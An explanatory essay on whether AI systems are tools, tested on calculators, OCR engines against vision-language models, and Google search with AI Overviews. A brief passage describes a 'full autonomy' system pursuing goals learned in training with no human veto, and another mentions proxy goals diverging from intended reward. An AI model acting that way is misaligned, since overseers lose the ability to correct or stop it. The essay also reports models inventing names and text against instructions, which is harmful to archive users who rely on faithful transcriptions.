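# The tool paradigm for AI: AI systems as software used through predefined functions and interfaces

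## What it means to treat an AI system as a tool

The tool paradigm is a way of thinking about artificial intelligence (AI) systems as ordinary software. A person picks one of the program's built-in functions, gets a result, and decides what to do with it. The name comes from Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022). Tallinn and Ngo first observe that the line between AI and other software is blurry. Search engines and optical character recognition (software that turns pictures of text into text) run on methods that people called AI at first, but mostly stopped calling that once they worked. It is therefore natural to expect that people will use future AI the way they use programs now, "to perform specific tasks, based on predefined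 affordances, via specially-designed interfaces".

Tallinn and Ngo define the tool paradigm mainly to explain why they think some future AI systems will fall outside it. Their explanation depends on what each part of the definition rules out.

### The parts of the definition

An AI system treated as a tool does one specific task, or a short list of them, and the person using it already has the task in mind.

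The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface that is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high affords sitting. Whether it does depends on the sitter, since an adult's knees are higher than a child's. Likewise, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

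Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 with his book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. One of his examples was a chair, which affords support and therefore sitting, and which people can also carry. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, point out that he conflated what someone can do with an object and what its appearance suggests they can do. Their example is a door with no handle or push plate. By Gibson's definition the door affords opening because someone can open it, but by Norman's 1988 usage it doesn't, because nothing about the door indicates which way it swings. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, accepted blame for the confusion and said he had meant "perceived affordances".

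The Edit menu of a word processor lists Cut, Copy and Paste. McGrenere and Ho treat the functions themselves, the things a user can make the program do, as the affordances, and the menu as information about them. Norman notes in the companion essay *Affordances and Design* that menus are fairly easy to understand because they describe the resulting action in words. Many functions have no such label. McGrenere and Ho mention "ls -la", a command that lists files when someone types it at a prompt, although nothing on the screen shows that it exists. A program can therefore have a completely fixed set of functions and an interface that doesn't show many of them.

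With the word "predefined", Tallinn and Ngo depart from Gibson, whose affordances are open-ended. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and nobody listed these uses beforehand. The tool paradigm covers only the uses that designers chose, built, and attached to some control. This is a stricter standard than that of everyday speech, in which a stone can be a tool.

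### Why general systems would not fit

Tallinn and Ngo argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, would not fit the tool paradigm because of its flexibility and autonomy. AGI did not exist when they wrote.

Flexibility is the ability to do more kinds of tasks than any interface could list. In a conventional program, each button or menu item corresponds to a function, and no designer can make a button for everything a capable person might do. People get around this with each other by talking, so Tallinn and Ngo expected natural language to become a key way to interact with AGI. They saw voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as already moving in that direction. Natural language did become the usual way to direct AI systems, well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent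 with Large Language Models*, describes the typical interface to a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, which people direct with written instructions) as a blank window for typing requests.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Someone who hands a complicated job to a colleague lets them make decisions along the way and react when circumstances change, rather than spelling out every possible course of action. An AGI running a company would have to work the same way over long stretches, and the people nominally in charge might know very little about what it was doing from day to day. Tallinn and Ngo conclude that it would be inaccurate to call such a system a tool those people were directly using.

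Autonomy is a stronger reason than flexibility to doubt that an AI system is a tool, because it conflicts with both the tool paradigm as Tallinn and Ngo define it and the everyday notion of a tool. Flexibility alone conflicts mainly with their definition, since the interface no longer lists the system's uses. A pen, which Gibson counts among the hand-held tools of enormous importance, has no list of tasks either, and a person can use it to write a will or draw a horse. It is still plainly a tool because the person's hand makes every stroke.

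An AI system's autonomy and generality can vary independently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives them separate scales, along with scales for efficacy and goal complexity. A system at the bottom of the autonomy scale depends entirely on its principal (the person or body it acts for) and can act only as the principal dictates. A Waymo self-driving car, one of the systems the paper profiles, does only one kind of job but decides when to change lanes without the passenger's input. ChatGPT-3.5, also profiled, will attempt almost any writing task but does nothing until someone enters a prompt.

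The opposite extreme from the tool paradigm is what Tallinn and Ngo call the full autonomy paradigm. The system acquires goals during training and pursues them for as long as it runs, and people may have neither control nor a veto. Those goals might well reflect human preferences, but nobody could step in if they didn't. Tallinn and Ngo credit Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky with the main discussions of such systems, and cite Stuart Russell's view that the present aims and methods of machine learning lead to this paradigm if extrapolated. The main argument for building such a system is competition. Once it makes better strategic decisions than a person, waiting for the person causes delay and gives an advantage to rivals who don't wait.

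Tallinn and Ngo do not regard that outcome as settled, and they propose a middle position, supervised delegation. A system of this kind performs tasks and makes decisions for a person on request. It has no lasting goals outside the task, and people keep monitoring and evaluating what it does. (An older term, "tool AI", which LessWrong, a discussion site, credits to Holden Karnofsky, belongs to a separate argument about whether a system should display its best option or act on it.)

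### Three claims in one phrase

People who say "AI is a tool" may be making a claim about how the system works, how people use it, or who is responsible for the results. They often switch between these claims without noticing.

As a claim about how an AI system works, calling it a tool means that it has no purposes of its own. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes this claim, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. According to the paper, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. ChatGPT's results vary because its developers deliberately built in randomness, and if a product fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it.

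Much of this is fair, but an AI system's purpose may not come entirely "from outside." Developers choose a training signal, but Tallinn and Ngo describe how a system can come out of training with a proxy goal instead, one that correlated with reward for most of training and diverges from it later. The system's purpose then differs from the one its developers intended. Whether a system counts as a mere tool also depends on the definition of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require humanlike mental states, so they would count a robot that can cross a room and do complex goal-directed work there as an agent, even if it holds no beliefs that resemble a person's. Under a stricter definition that requires such states, the same robot would be a mere tool.

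As a claim about use, calling an AI system a tool describes a working arrangement between people and the system. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long argued for this arrangement, prefers a "powerful tool" to an artificial teammate. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) explains what his preference implies for a workplace: the tool supplies only reliable functions, human intellect supplies everything else, and trained users stay in control. Whether a product works this way depends on how it is designed.

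Shneiderman's correspondence with Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, shows that a person can accept one of the two claims while questioning the other. Shneiderman wrote that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed about what the machines are but objected that the phrase may understate the practical stakes. In his view, AI systems, unlike hammers, reshape what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and obscure who is accountable, precisely because people deploy them as if they had agency.

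When an AI system is treated as a tool, responsibility stays with people. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) describe a "tool conception" in which officials use AI for set purposes and remain responsible, as they did with earlier office software. They acknowledge that this conception is harder to maintain now that a few large providers sell general-purpose systems and increasingly present them as agents. But they deny that responsibility must therefore be lost. When it is, they blame design decisions in the technology and in the institution that adopted it. Their remedy includes clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system is working correctly.

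*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an AI agent is an actor in society whose actions can open a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody is responsible. Responsibility becomes even less clear when agents can hire people to do physical jobs. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead centers responsibility for the service on the agent, as a proxy for its designer's intent, and gives the end user final responsibility for having used the whole chain.

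Schmitz and Bryson seem to be right on the narrow point. Laws and institutions determine who is responsible for a result, and they can hold someone responsible even when nobody steered the system step by step. But this doesn't give that person any way to check the work, and assigning blame without control is a poor arrangement.

Writers seem to use the word "tool" loosely, calling AI a tool while also describing it as acting. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed 366 titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education and counted 447 places where a term for AI came shortly before one of the verbs on his lists. The verb was one of action in 352 of these places and one of responsibility in none. Abstracts that mainly presented AI as a tool had the highest rate of action verbs, about 119 per hundred records, compared with 75 for those that presented it as infrastructure.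 Poudyal's explanation is that descriptions of tools generally list capabilities. He used a word-matching rule without full grammatical analysis and covered abstracts in only one field, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a program with no goals of its own reorganises a company's files overnight after a single instruction. The claim about mechanism is true, but the claim about use is false because no person chose the individual moves. If a contract is lost, who is responsible depends on the law and the company's agreement with its supplier, and it might well be the employee who typed the instruction.

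### Four questions, and a pocket calculator

Tallinn and Ngo's definition, together with their two reasons for doubting it, comes down to four questions about any particular system:

1. Are the functions fixed in advance?
2. Does the interface show them all?
3. Who chooses each action?
4. Does anything happen without a command?

The questions about functions and interface test for flexibility, and the questions about choice and commands test for autonomy. Choice and commands need separate questions because a system can fail one and pass the other. An alarm clock rings without anyone touching it, although its owner chose the time. A taxi driver sets off only when told to, but then chooses the route. All four questions bear mostly on the claim about use, and none of them settles who is responsible.

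A pocket calculator makes a good first case. Its functions are fixed: the manufacturer built in addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and perhaps a square root, and no amount of pressing will get it to translate a letter. (It can also serve as a paperweight, which Gibson would count as an affordance and the tool paradigm would not.)

A calculator's interface shows nearly everything it can do, since each key is labeled with its function. One small exception is that pressing the equals key again repeats the last operation on many calculators, though no label shows this.

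When an AI system is treated as a tool, the person using it chooses each action. A calculator's chip goes through many internal steps to extract a square root, but the function determines all of them, so the user doesn't miss any decisions.

A tool does almost nothing without a command. Many calculators switch themselves off after a few idle minutes, but this exception is fixed and harmless.

When a calculator gives a wrong total, people hold the user or the manufacturer responsible, not the calculator. If a shopkeeper keys in the wrong price, the mistake is hers; if the chip adds wrongly, the manufacturer has sold a defective product.

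The word "tool" can also cause confusion because in current AI engineering it means a program that an AI agent calls. An agent is a system that selects actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 such tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside software, and sorts them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. For example, a tool that clicks a computer mouse lets an agent do a wide range of computer tasks. In this usage the AI system uses the tools, and each additional tool for acting expands what the system can do without a person operating it.

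## Optical character recognition

Tallinn and Ngo cite optical character recognition (OCR) as one example of AI that became ordinary software. OCR is harder than arithmetic, since a scan may be faint, crooked or stained, and no program gets every page right. Still, a traditional OCR engine fits the tool paradigm nearly as well as a pocket calculator does. Practitioners are increasingly replacing these engines with vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. These models do the same job but fit the paradigm less well, because their mistakes have a different source.

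### How Tesseract turns a scan into text

Tesseract is an OCR engine that Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and released as open source in late 2005. Its original author, Ray Smith, describes the classic design step by step in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (2007). The engine starts from a binary image, in which every pixel is either black or white. A person or an earlier stage of the software has to convert the scan to that form. On an unevenly lit page, the conversion can erase part of the text, and the engine can misread a dark border around the edge as letters.

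Tesseract then traces the outline of each connected patch of ink. It groups nested outlines, such as the inner and outer edges of an "o", into units called blobs.

To find the lines of text, Tesseract sets aside blobs much smaller than the median height, which are probably punctuation, accents or specks of dirt. It sorts the rest from left to right while tracking the slope of the page, fits a baseline under each line (curved if necessary, since pages bend near a book's spine), and puts the small blobs back. It then splits the lines into words at the gaps. If a gap is too narrow to be clearly a space, Tesseract decides after recognising the letters.

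According to Smith, Tesseract recognises a character by breaking its outline into 50 to 100 short segments, each with a position and an angle, and matching them against stored prototypes. A quick comparison produces a shortlist of characters, and a slower one gives each a distance, which is smaller for a better match. Because the segments are so short, an "h" with a break in its stem still matches most of the prototype for "h". If a word scores badly, Tesseract tries cutting its worst-matching blob, for instance where an "r" touches an "m", and then tries joining fragments.

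Tesseract goes over each page twice. It uses the words it recognised well the first time as examples of that page's typeface, which helps it with the words it recognised badly. The output is a file, and San Diego State University's *Using Tesseract* lists plain text, PDF and hOCR (a format that also records where the text was on the page) among the available formats.

Tesseract uses some knowledge of language. For each way of dividing a word into characters, it picks the best candidate in several categories, such as frequent words, dictionary words, numbers and the closest raw match. It multiplies each candidate's distance by a constant for its category and outputs the candidate with the lowest result, so a dictionary word can beat a string that matches the ink slightly better. But the dictionary's influence is limited. *Adapting the Tesseract Open Source OCR Engine for Multilingual OCR*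 (Smith, Antonova and Lee, 2009) explains that the dictionary search covers only combinations of letters that the shape comparison has already proposed. If a page has the misprint "prbolem" in clear type, the dictionary could produce "problem" only if the shape comparison had proposed an "o" for what is plainly a "b".

The default engine has changed since then. Tesseract's documentation describes a neural network, introduced in version 4, that takes an image of a whole line and produces its characters. The network is harder to follow than a table of distances, and training on lines of text can presumably teach it which letters tend to follow which, but its function is still to transcribe a line of text.

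Users also have some control over how the software handles language. Choosing a language selects its character set and dictionary, according to the copy of the manual distributed with the operating system DragonFly BSD. *TESSERACT(1)*, the manual page in the Debian operating system, explains how to turn off the normal dictionary and load a different word list.

### Tesseract and the four questions

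Tesseract's functions are fixed in advance. It turns pictures of text into text and has no options for summarising or translating that text.

People run Tesseract by typing a command, so its options are hidden until someone looks them up, like McGrenere and Ho's example of "ls -la". This is a nuisance for beginners, but it doesn't make the program more open-ended, because the list of options is finite and another command prints the adjustable parameters.

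For each run, the user chooses the file, the language and the output format. Tesseract determines many details itself, such as where to cut a blob, but they all go into one result, which the user can compare with the scan.

Tesseract runs only when the user gives it a command. It adapts to the typeface of a page while processing it, and stops once it has produced the output.

These answers are close to the calculator's, which makes Tesseract about the clearest example of an AI system that fits the tool paradigm. The main difference is that Tesseract is often wrong, though its errors usually have a visible cause. Someone who finds "rn" where the original has "m" can look at the scan and see a smudge or cramped type, then rescan the page or type the correction.

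### What a vision-language model does differently

A vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into numbers, a connector that converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. The user supplies a scan and a written request, and the model, which developers have trained to follow such requests, generates the transcription piece by piece. Each piece depends on the image, the text generated so far, and what training has made probable.

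For ordinary text in clear type, all of these point to the same word. For an unusual string they can conflict, and the model sometimes chooses the more probable word, transcribing "prbolem" as "problem". Unlike Tesseract, the model has no separate dictionary for the user to turn off, because its knowledge of the language is in the same network that produces the transcription.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a study from Amazon published in July, measured this effect, which they call rewriting. They took web pages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered the text as 1,455 single-page documents. They used three kinds of alteration:

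- **Scrambling** shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Chinese has no spaces between words, so they left it out there.
- **Visual substitution** swaps letters for similar-looking ones, giving "stsndord".
- **Random substitution** gives strings like "xkpmewqi".

The altered text was fully legible, so a system needed only to copy it. The team tested 15 systems: two traditional engines (Tesseract and docTR), five vision-language models specialised for OCR, and eight general-purpose ones. The prompt for the general-purpose models was "Extract all text from this document image. Output document text only."

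Their main measure was word error rate (WER), which counts the changes needed to turn the correct text into the system's output:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct text. Suppose a ten-word page reads "We found a prbolem with the lock on the door", and a model outputs "problem" but copies the other nine words correctly. Then S is 1, D and I are 0, and the WER is 1/10, or 10%. If the model also drops the word "on", D is 1 and the WER is 20%.

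The correct text for this test includes the misprint. If the team had used the writer's intended sentence instead, the model that rewrote it would have had an error rate of 0%, and an engine that copied the misprint faithfully would have had 10%. The printed and intended versions are identical when the text has no misprints, so an ordinary benchmark doesn't show whether a system copies or corrects.

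The English results for seven of the systems are below. The rise is the largest increase, in percentage points, that any alteration caused.

| System | Type | WER on unaltered text | Largest rise in WER | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that were rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31% | 0.72 | 0.69% | 0% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55% | 0.45 | 0.80% | 0% |
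| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.16% | 0.84 | 1.15% | 16.16% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 0.25% | 3.42 | 4.81% | 58.63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose | 0.34% | 0.23 | 0.60% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose | 0.22% | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27.35% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose | 1.38% | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46.37% |

The traditional engines' error rates rose by less than 0.8 percentage points, while the general-purpose models' rose by up to 6.9. On an average English page of 599 words, InternVL3.5-4B went from about 8 errors to about 50, and Tesseract from about 2 to about 6. InternVL3.5-4B was an outlier, however, and error rates rose by less than 3.5 points for most of the other general-purpose models and all the OCR-specialised ones.

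The last column covers only the scrambled words that a system got wrong, though Lee and colleagues at one point describe its figures as shares of all the scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, and 58.63% of those errors restored the original word, so it changed roughly 2.8% of all the scrambled words back to the original. By the same calculation, InternVL3.5-4B changed back about 4.8%. The systems therefore transcribed most scrambled words as printed, but a few percent is still a lot for a lawyer or an archivist who needs the exact wording and has no list of the words that changed.

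The models also misread more of the intact words when other words on the page were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B, another general-purpose model, misread 0.40% of words on unaltered pages and 2.93% of intact words on pages with scrambling, about seven times the rate. Tesseract's error rate rose from 0.40% to 0.57%.

To find out when rewriting happens, the team highlighted single words and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. It rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the visually altered ones, but none of the random strings, which resemble no real word. It rewrote 10% of scrambled six-letter words and none with eight or more letters. The model didn't seem to be overlooking the misprints, since its attention to the highlighted area generally went up when the word was altered. Rewriting depended on how far the alteration had shifted the model's internal representation of the word. Of 20 rewritten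 scrambled words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the representation had shifted least.

Gemini-3-Flash shows that a general-purpose model doesn't have to rewrite, so the label "general-purpose" doesn't indicate how faithfully a particular model will transcribe. None of its errors on scrambled English words were rewritings, and its error rate rose by no more than Tesseract's. It did worse in Korean, where the rise was between 1.3 and 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the strength of a model's language prior (its built-in expectations about text). Gemini-3-Flash's results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of that explanation. So are their tests of Qwen models in several sizes, in which the damage peaked at 4 billion parameters and didn't grow in the larger models.

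A user can ask a vision-language model not to correct anything, but this only makes corrections less likely. Lee and colleagues warned two Qwen models about typos and told them to transcribe everything exactly. The instructions cut the rise in errors by roughly 30 to 50%, but they also increased the error rate on unaltered pages, in one model from 0.29% to 0.66%. Tesseract, by contrast, has a setting that stops it from loading its dictionary, according to Debian's manual page.

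The test documents were artificial, with clean type and deliberate misprints. A further check used 150 real PDFs, in which systems had to find Amazon's ten-character product codes. Models that worked directly from the page images had a median score of 68.6%, compared with 93.5% when an OCR system first transcribed the pages and a language model then searched the text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the searching, and it is probably much more capable than the small models that worked from images.

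### Old books and dictatorship files

Two other studies from 2026 used historical documents, where transcription is difficult and exact wording matters. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (*Reading or Guessing?*, 2026) compared five vision-language models with Tesseract and Kraken, another traditional engine, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On pages they rendered with altered characters, they found the same contrast as Lee and colleagues, but larger. In Greek, the median character error rate (the same formula, applied to characters) rose by 12.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models and by 2.8 to 6.1 points for the traditional engines. In Arabic, it rose by 10.6 to 26.2 points for the vision-language models and by 2.5 to 5.7 points for the traditional engines.

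Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the models may be repairing the text, or may just be worse at unfamiliar sequences of letters. To distinguish these explanations for Greek, the team compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced one real word with another, the image contributed less than it did to ordinary letter confusions, but with Qwen3-VL-8B it contributed more. A plausible wrong word therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the image.

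On real scans, neither traditional engines nor vision-language models were consistently more accurate. Kraken, a traditional engine trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 3.1% in Arabic, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model. In Greek, it tied with one of the vision-language models at 4.1%. Tesseract, a traditional engine without such training, was worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek and all of them in Arabic. Only the vision-language models repeated text endlessly, inserted formatting code, or put Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. A traditional engine's output is tied more closely to the length and alphabet of the scanned line.

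*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for vision-language models. It tested 18 system configurations on 175 page images from a mostly typewritten archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Microfilming and scanning had degraded the pages to varying extents. The best model, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median word error rate of 5.01%, compared with 29.63% for Tesseract.

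This large advantage comes partly from the same knowledge of language that causes rewriting. People also use context to make out a faded word. Even on Lee and colleagues' clean pages, Tesseract's word error rate in Korean was 40.10%, against 4.03% for olmOCR-2-7B, which rewrote text the most in their breakdown of English errors. An engine that leaves misprints uncorrected is still of little use if it can't read the language. For someone searching a large archive, the corrected "problem" may well be more useful than the printed "prbolem".

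But when Gardella and colleagues examined the transcriptions, they found errors that weren't visible in the averages. The models corrected spelling inconsistently: Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes") alone. "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep), so correcting it means choosing between them. Models also added people to lists of names and replaced names and countries with different ones. Given a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models produced plausible words, which differed from model to model. The team had prompted the models to mark unreadable text as illegible and had included the sentence "Do not invent missing text."

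Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their study can't establish how common they are. The examples show why a low error rate isn't enough. Replacing one surname with another counts as a single substitution, the same as misreading a letter in "the". In an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, the wrong surname could make it appear that someone attended a meeting they didn't.

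### What the user loses

A person who uses a vision-language model for OCR still chooses the task and decides what to do with the resulting text. The model only transcribes the image, so it is no more autonomous than Tesseract. Its generality still matters because its ability to produce fluent text on almost any subject also affects how it transcribes.

Someone proofreading Tesseract's output can concentrate on the stained and faded parts of the scan, and many of the errors are obvious from the text alone, although a traditional engine can also turn one real word into another. This approach is much less reliable with a vision-language model. Gardella and colleagues found that most of the substituted words and names were in places where the scan was clearly legible, and the replacements read naturally. A proofreader would have to check the clean passages against the original too, particularly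 names, dates and numbers.

Running a traditional engine alongside the model might reduce that work, because a person could check only the places where the two transcriptions differ. Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining systems, because the two types seem to fail in different places in their examples, but they say that this needs more experiments.

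## Web search engines

Search engines are Tallinn and Ngo's other example of AI that became ordinary software. A vision-language model that transcribes scans does the same job as Tesseract, but Google Search now does more than it used to. For most of its history it returned lists of links, and since 2024 Google has added written answers, conversation, phone calls to shops, and agents that monitor the web in the background.

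### How a classic engine ranks pages

A classic search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, follows the links on each page to find more pages and returns later to pick up changes. An indexer then makes a list of words and records the pages where each one occurs, like the index at the back of a book. When someone searches for "sourdough starter", the engine looks up each word and finds the pages that contain both. There may be thousands, so it has to put them in order.

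Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described an early version of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). It scored each page on how well it matched the query, taking into account whether the words were in the title, how large the type was and how close together they stood. It combined this score with another, PageRank, which depends only on the links between pages. A page has a high PageRank if other pages with a high PageRank link to it:

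PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, and C(T1) is the number of links on page T1. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. At 0.85, every page gets a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its own score, split equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A baker's blog links to a flour mill and to a guide to sourdough, the mill links to the guide, and the guide links back to the blog. Then:

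- blog = 0.15 + 0.85 × guide
- mill = 0.15 + 0.85 × blog/2
- guide = 0.15 + 0.85 × (blog/2 + mill)

Each score depends on the others, so the engine starts from a guess, such as 1 for every page, and recalculates all three until they stop changing.

| Round | Blog | Mill | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.425 |
| 2 | 1.361 | 0.575 | 1.064 |
| 3 | 1.054 | 0.729 | 1.217 |
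| Final | 1.163 | 0.644 | 1.192 |

The guide ranks first because both of the other pages link to it. The blog and the mill have one incoming link each, but the blog scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from the guide, which has only one outgoing link and passes 1.013 to it. The blog splits its contribution between two links and passes 0.494 to the mill. Brin and Page pictured a bored surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. In this small web, the surfer would spend about 40% of the time on the guide, 39% on the blog and 21% on the mill.

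### One query, one list

The classic search engine has a fixed function. Users can type any words into the search box, and they always get a list of existing pages. The interface makes this function obvious and hides only a few refinements, such as typing "site:" to search a single website. The crawler runs without any command from users, but they see none of its work until they search.

The user also makes the important choices. They see a title, an address and a short extract for each result, pick one, and judge whether the source is reliable, for example whether a flour mill is a good authority on sourdough. If the page doesn't help, they go back and pick another.

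This description had become less accurate long before generative AI, partly because engineers had begun to adjust rankings using people's clicks. Thorsten Joachims showed how in *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002). If someone skips the first two results and opens the third, the third was probably better for that query, and a learning algorithm can fit a ranking to many such comparisons. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the US government's antitrust trial in 2023 that Google's ranking also uses click records. No designer writes out the whole rule for this kind of ranking, and each person's clicks slightly alter what other people see.

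Website owners learned to write pages to raise their ranking. The mill's owner could create ten empty pages that link to the mill. Each has the basic score of 0.15 and passes on about 0.13, so together they give the mill about 1.3, twice its previous total. In a web this small, much of the gain would flow on to the guide and the blog, but the mill mainly competes with other mills. A page that reached the top by cheating was still only a suggestion to the user, shown with its publisher's address.

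### Answers above the links

On May 14, 2024, Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president in charge of Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search: Let Google do the searching for you* (2024) that the company was introducing AI Overviews across the United States. An AI Overview is a short written answer that usually appears above the links. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes the answer, and the existing ranking systems find pages to support it. The overview links to some of those pages.

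Google's systems also determine which searches get an overview. The company says it shows one when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and confidence in the summary's quality is high. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google doesn't publish the criteria or thresholds. According to a Google help page from June 2024, users couldn't turn the feature off, but they could select a "Web" filter after each search to see only links.

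AI Overviews mainly changed one of the four answers, the one about who chooses. The software now picks the sources, reads them and selects what to repeat, and users have to make a deliberate effort to do that work themselves. They still write the query and can still open any link. The software's function has also widened a little, to include composing text as well as finding it.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with an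 overview than after visiting one without (26% against 16%).

These differences remained when the team controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. But overviews tend to appear for questions, and someone with a simple question may not have wanted to click anyway. The team also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen different pages from those in the data.

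In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided both problems with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed AI Overviews for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When it removed an overview, the links moved up to fill the gap, and over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

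| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

About 42% of searches triggered an overview, and showing it reduced clicks on those searches by 38%. (PPC Land reports that the paper's June 2026 revision gives 39.8%.) In the other searches, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups behaved about the same, as expected. The whole effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, but Google doesn't place overviews at random, so the type of query may explain part of that. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, also found a loss of traffic when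 they compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages.

Google describes the effects differently. Reid wrote in 2024 that people with AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied, and that a link in an overview gets more clicks than the same page would as an ordinary listing. The company added in 2025 that people who click through from these pages tend to stay longer on the site. It gave no figures for these claims. In the experiment, people searched about equally often with and without overviews, and rated their satisfaction at about 4 out of 5 either way. In a later summary of their results, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited, and only about 8% of all clicks came from links inside overviews. They didn't directly test Reid's claim about ordinary listings. A five-point rating after two weeks could also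 miss small time savings, but people who didn't notice that the overviews were gone can't have relied on them very heavily.

Even among people who saw no overviews, half of all searches ended without a click to an outside website. Google had been showing extracts and other ready-made answers for over a decade, so the picture of users carefully comparing sources was already partly idealised.

### Whether the answers are right

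Skipping the sources does less harm if the summary is accurate. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article as reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions and answers that OpenAI compiled. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

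The share of correct overviews that linked to pages that didn't fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Oumi calculates that only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about 3 percentage points on a version of the test that Google has corrected. That reply deals fairly well with the errors but not with the objection about what people search for. The 91% is a score on hard trivia, so it doesn't show how often an overview is right about shop opening hours or a rash. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the error rate to all of Google's searches, including the many that show no overview.

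The figures on support are less reliable than those on accuracy. Oumi used its own language model to judge whether the sources supported each claim, and it describes checking only 25 accurate overviews by hand. It compared the claims with the passages that the links pointed to, so support elsewhere on a page could have been counted as missing. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it promotes its checking model in the same post.

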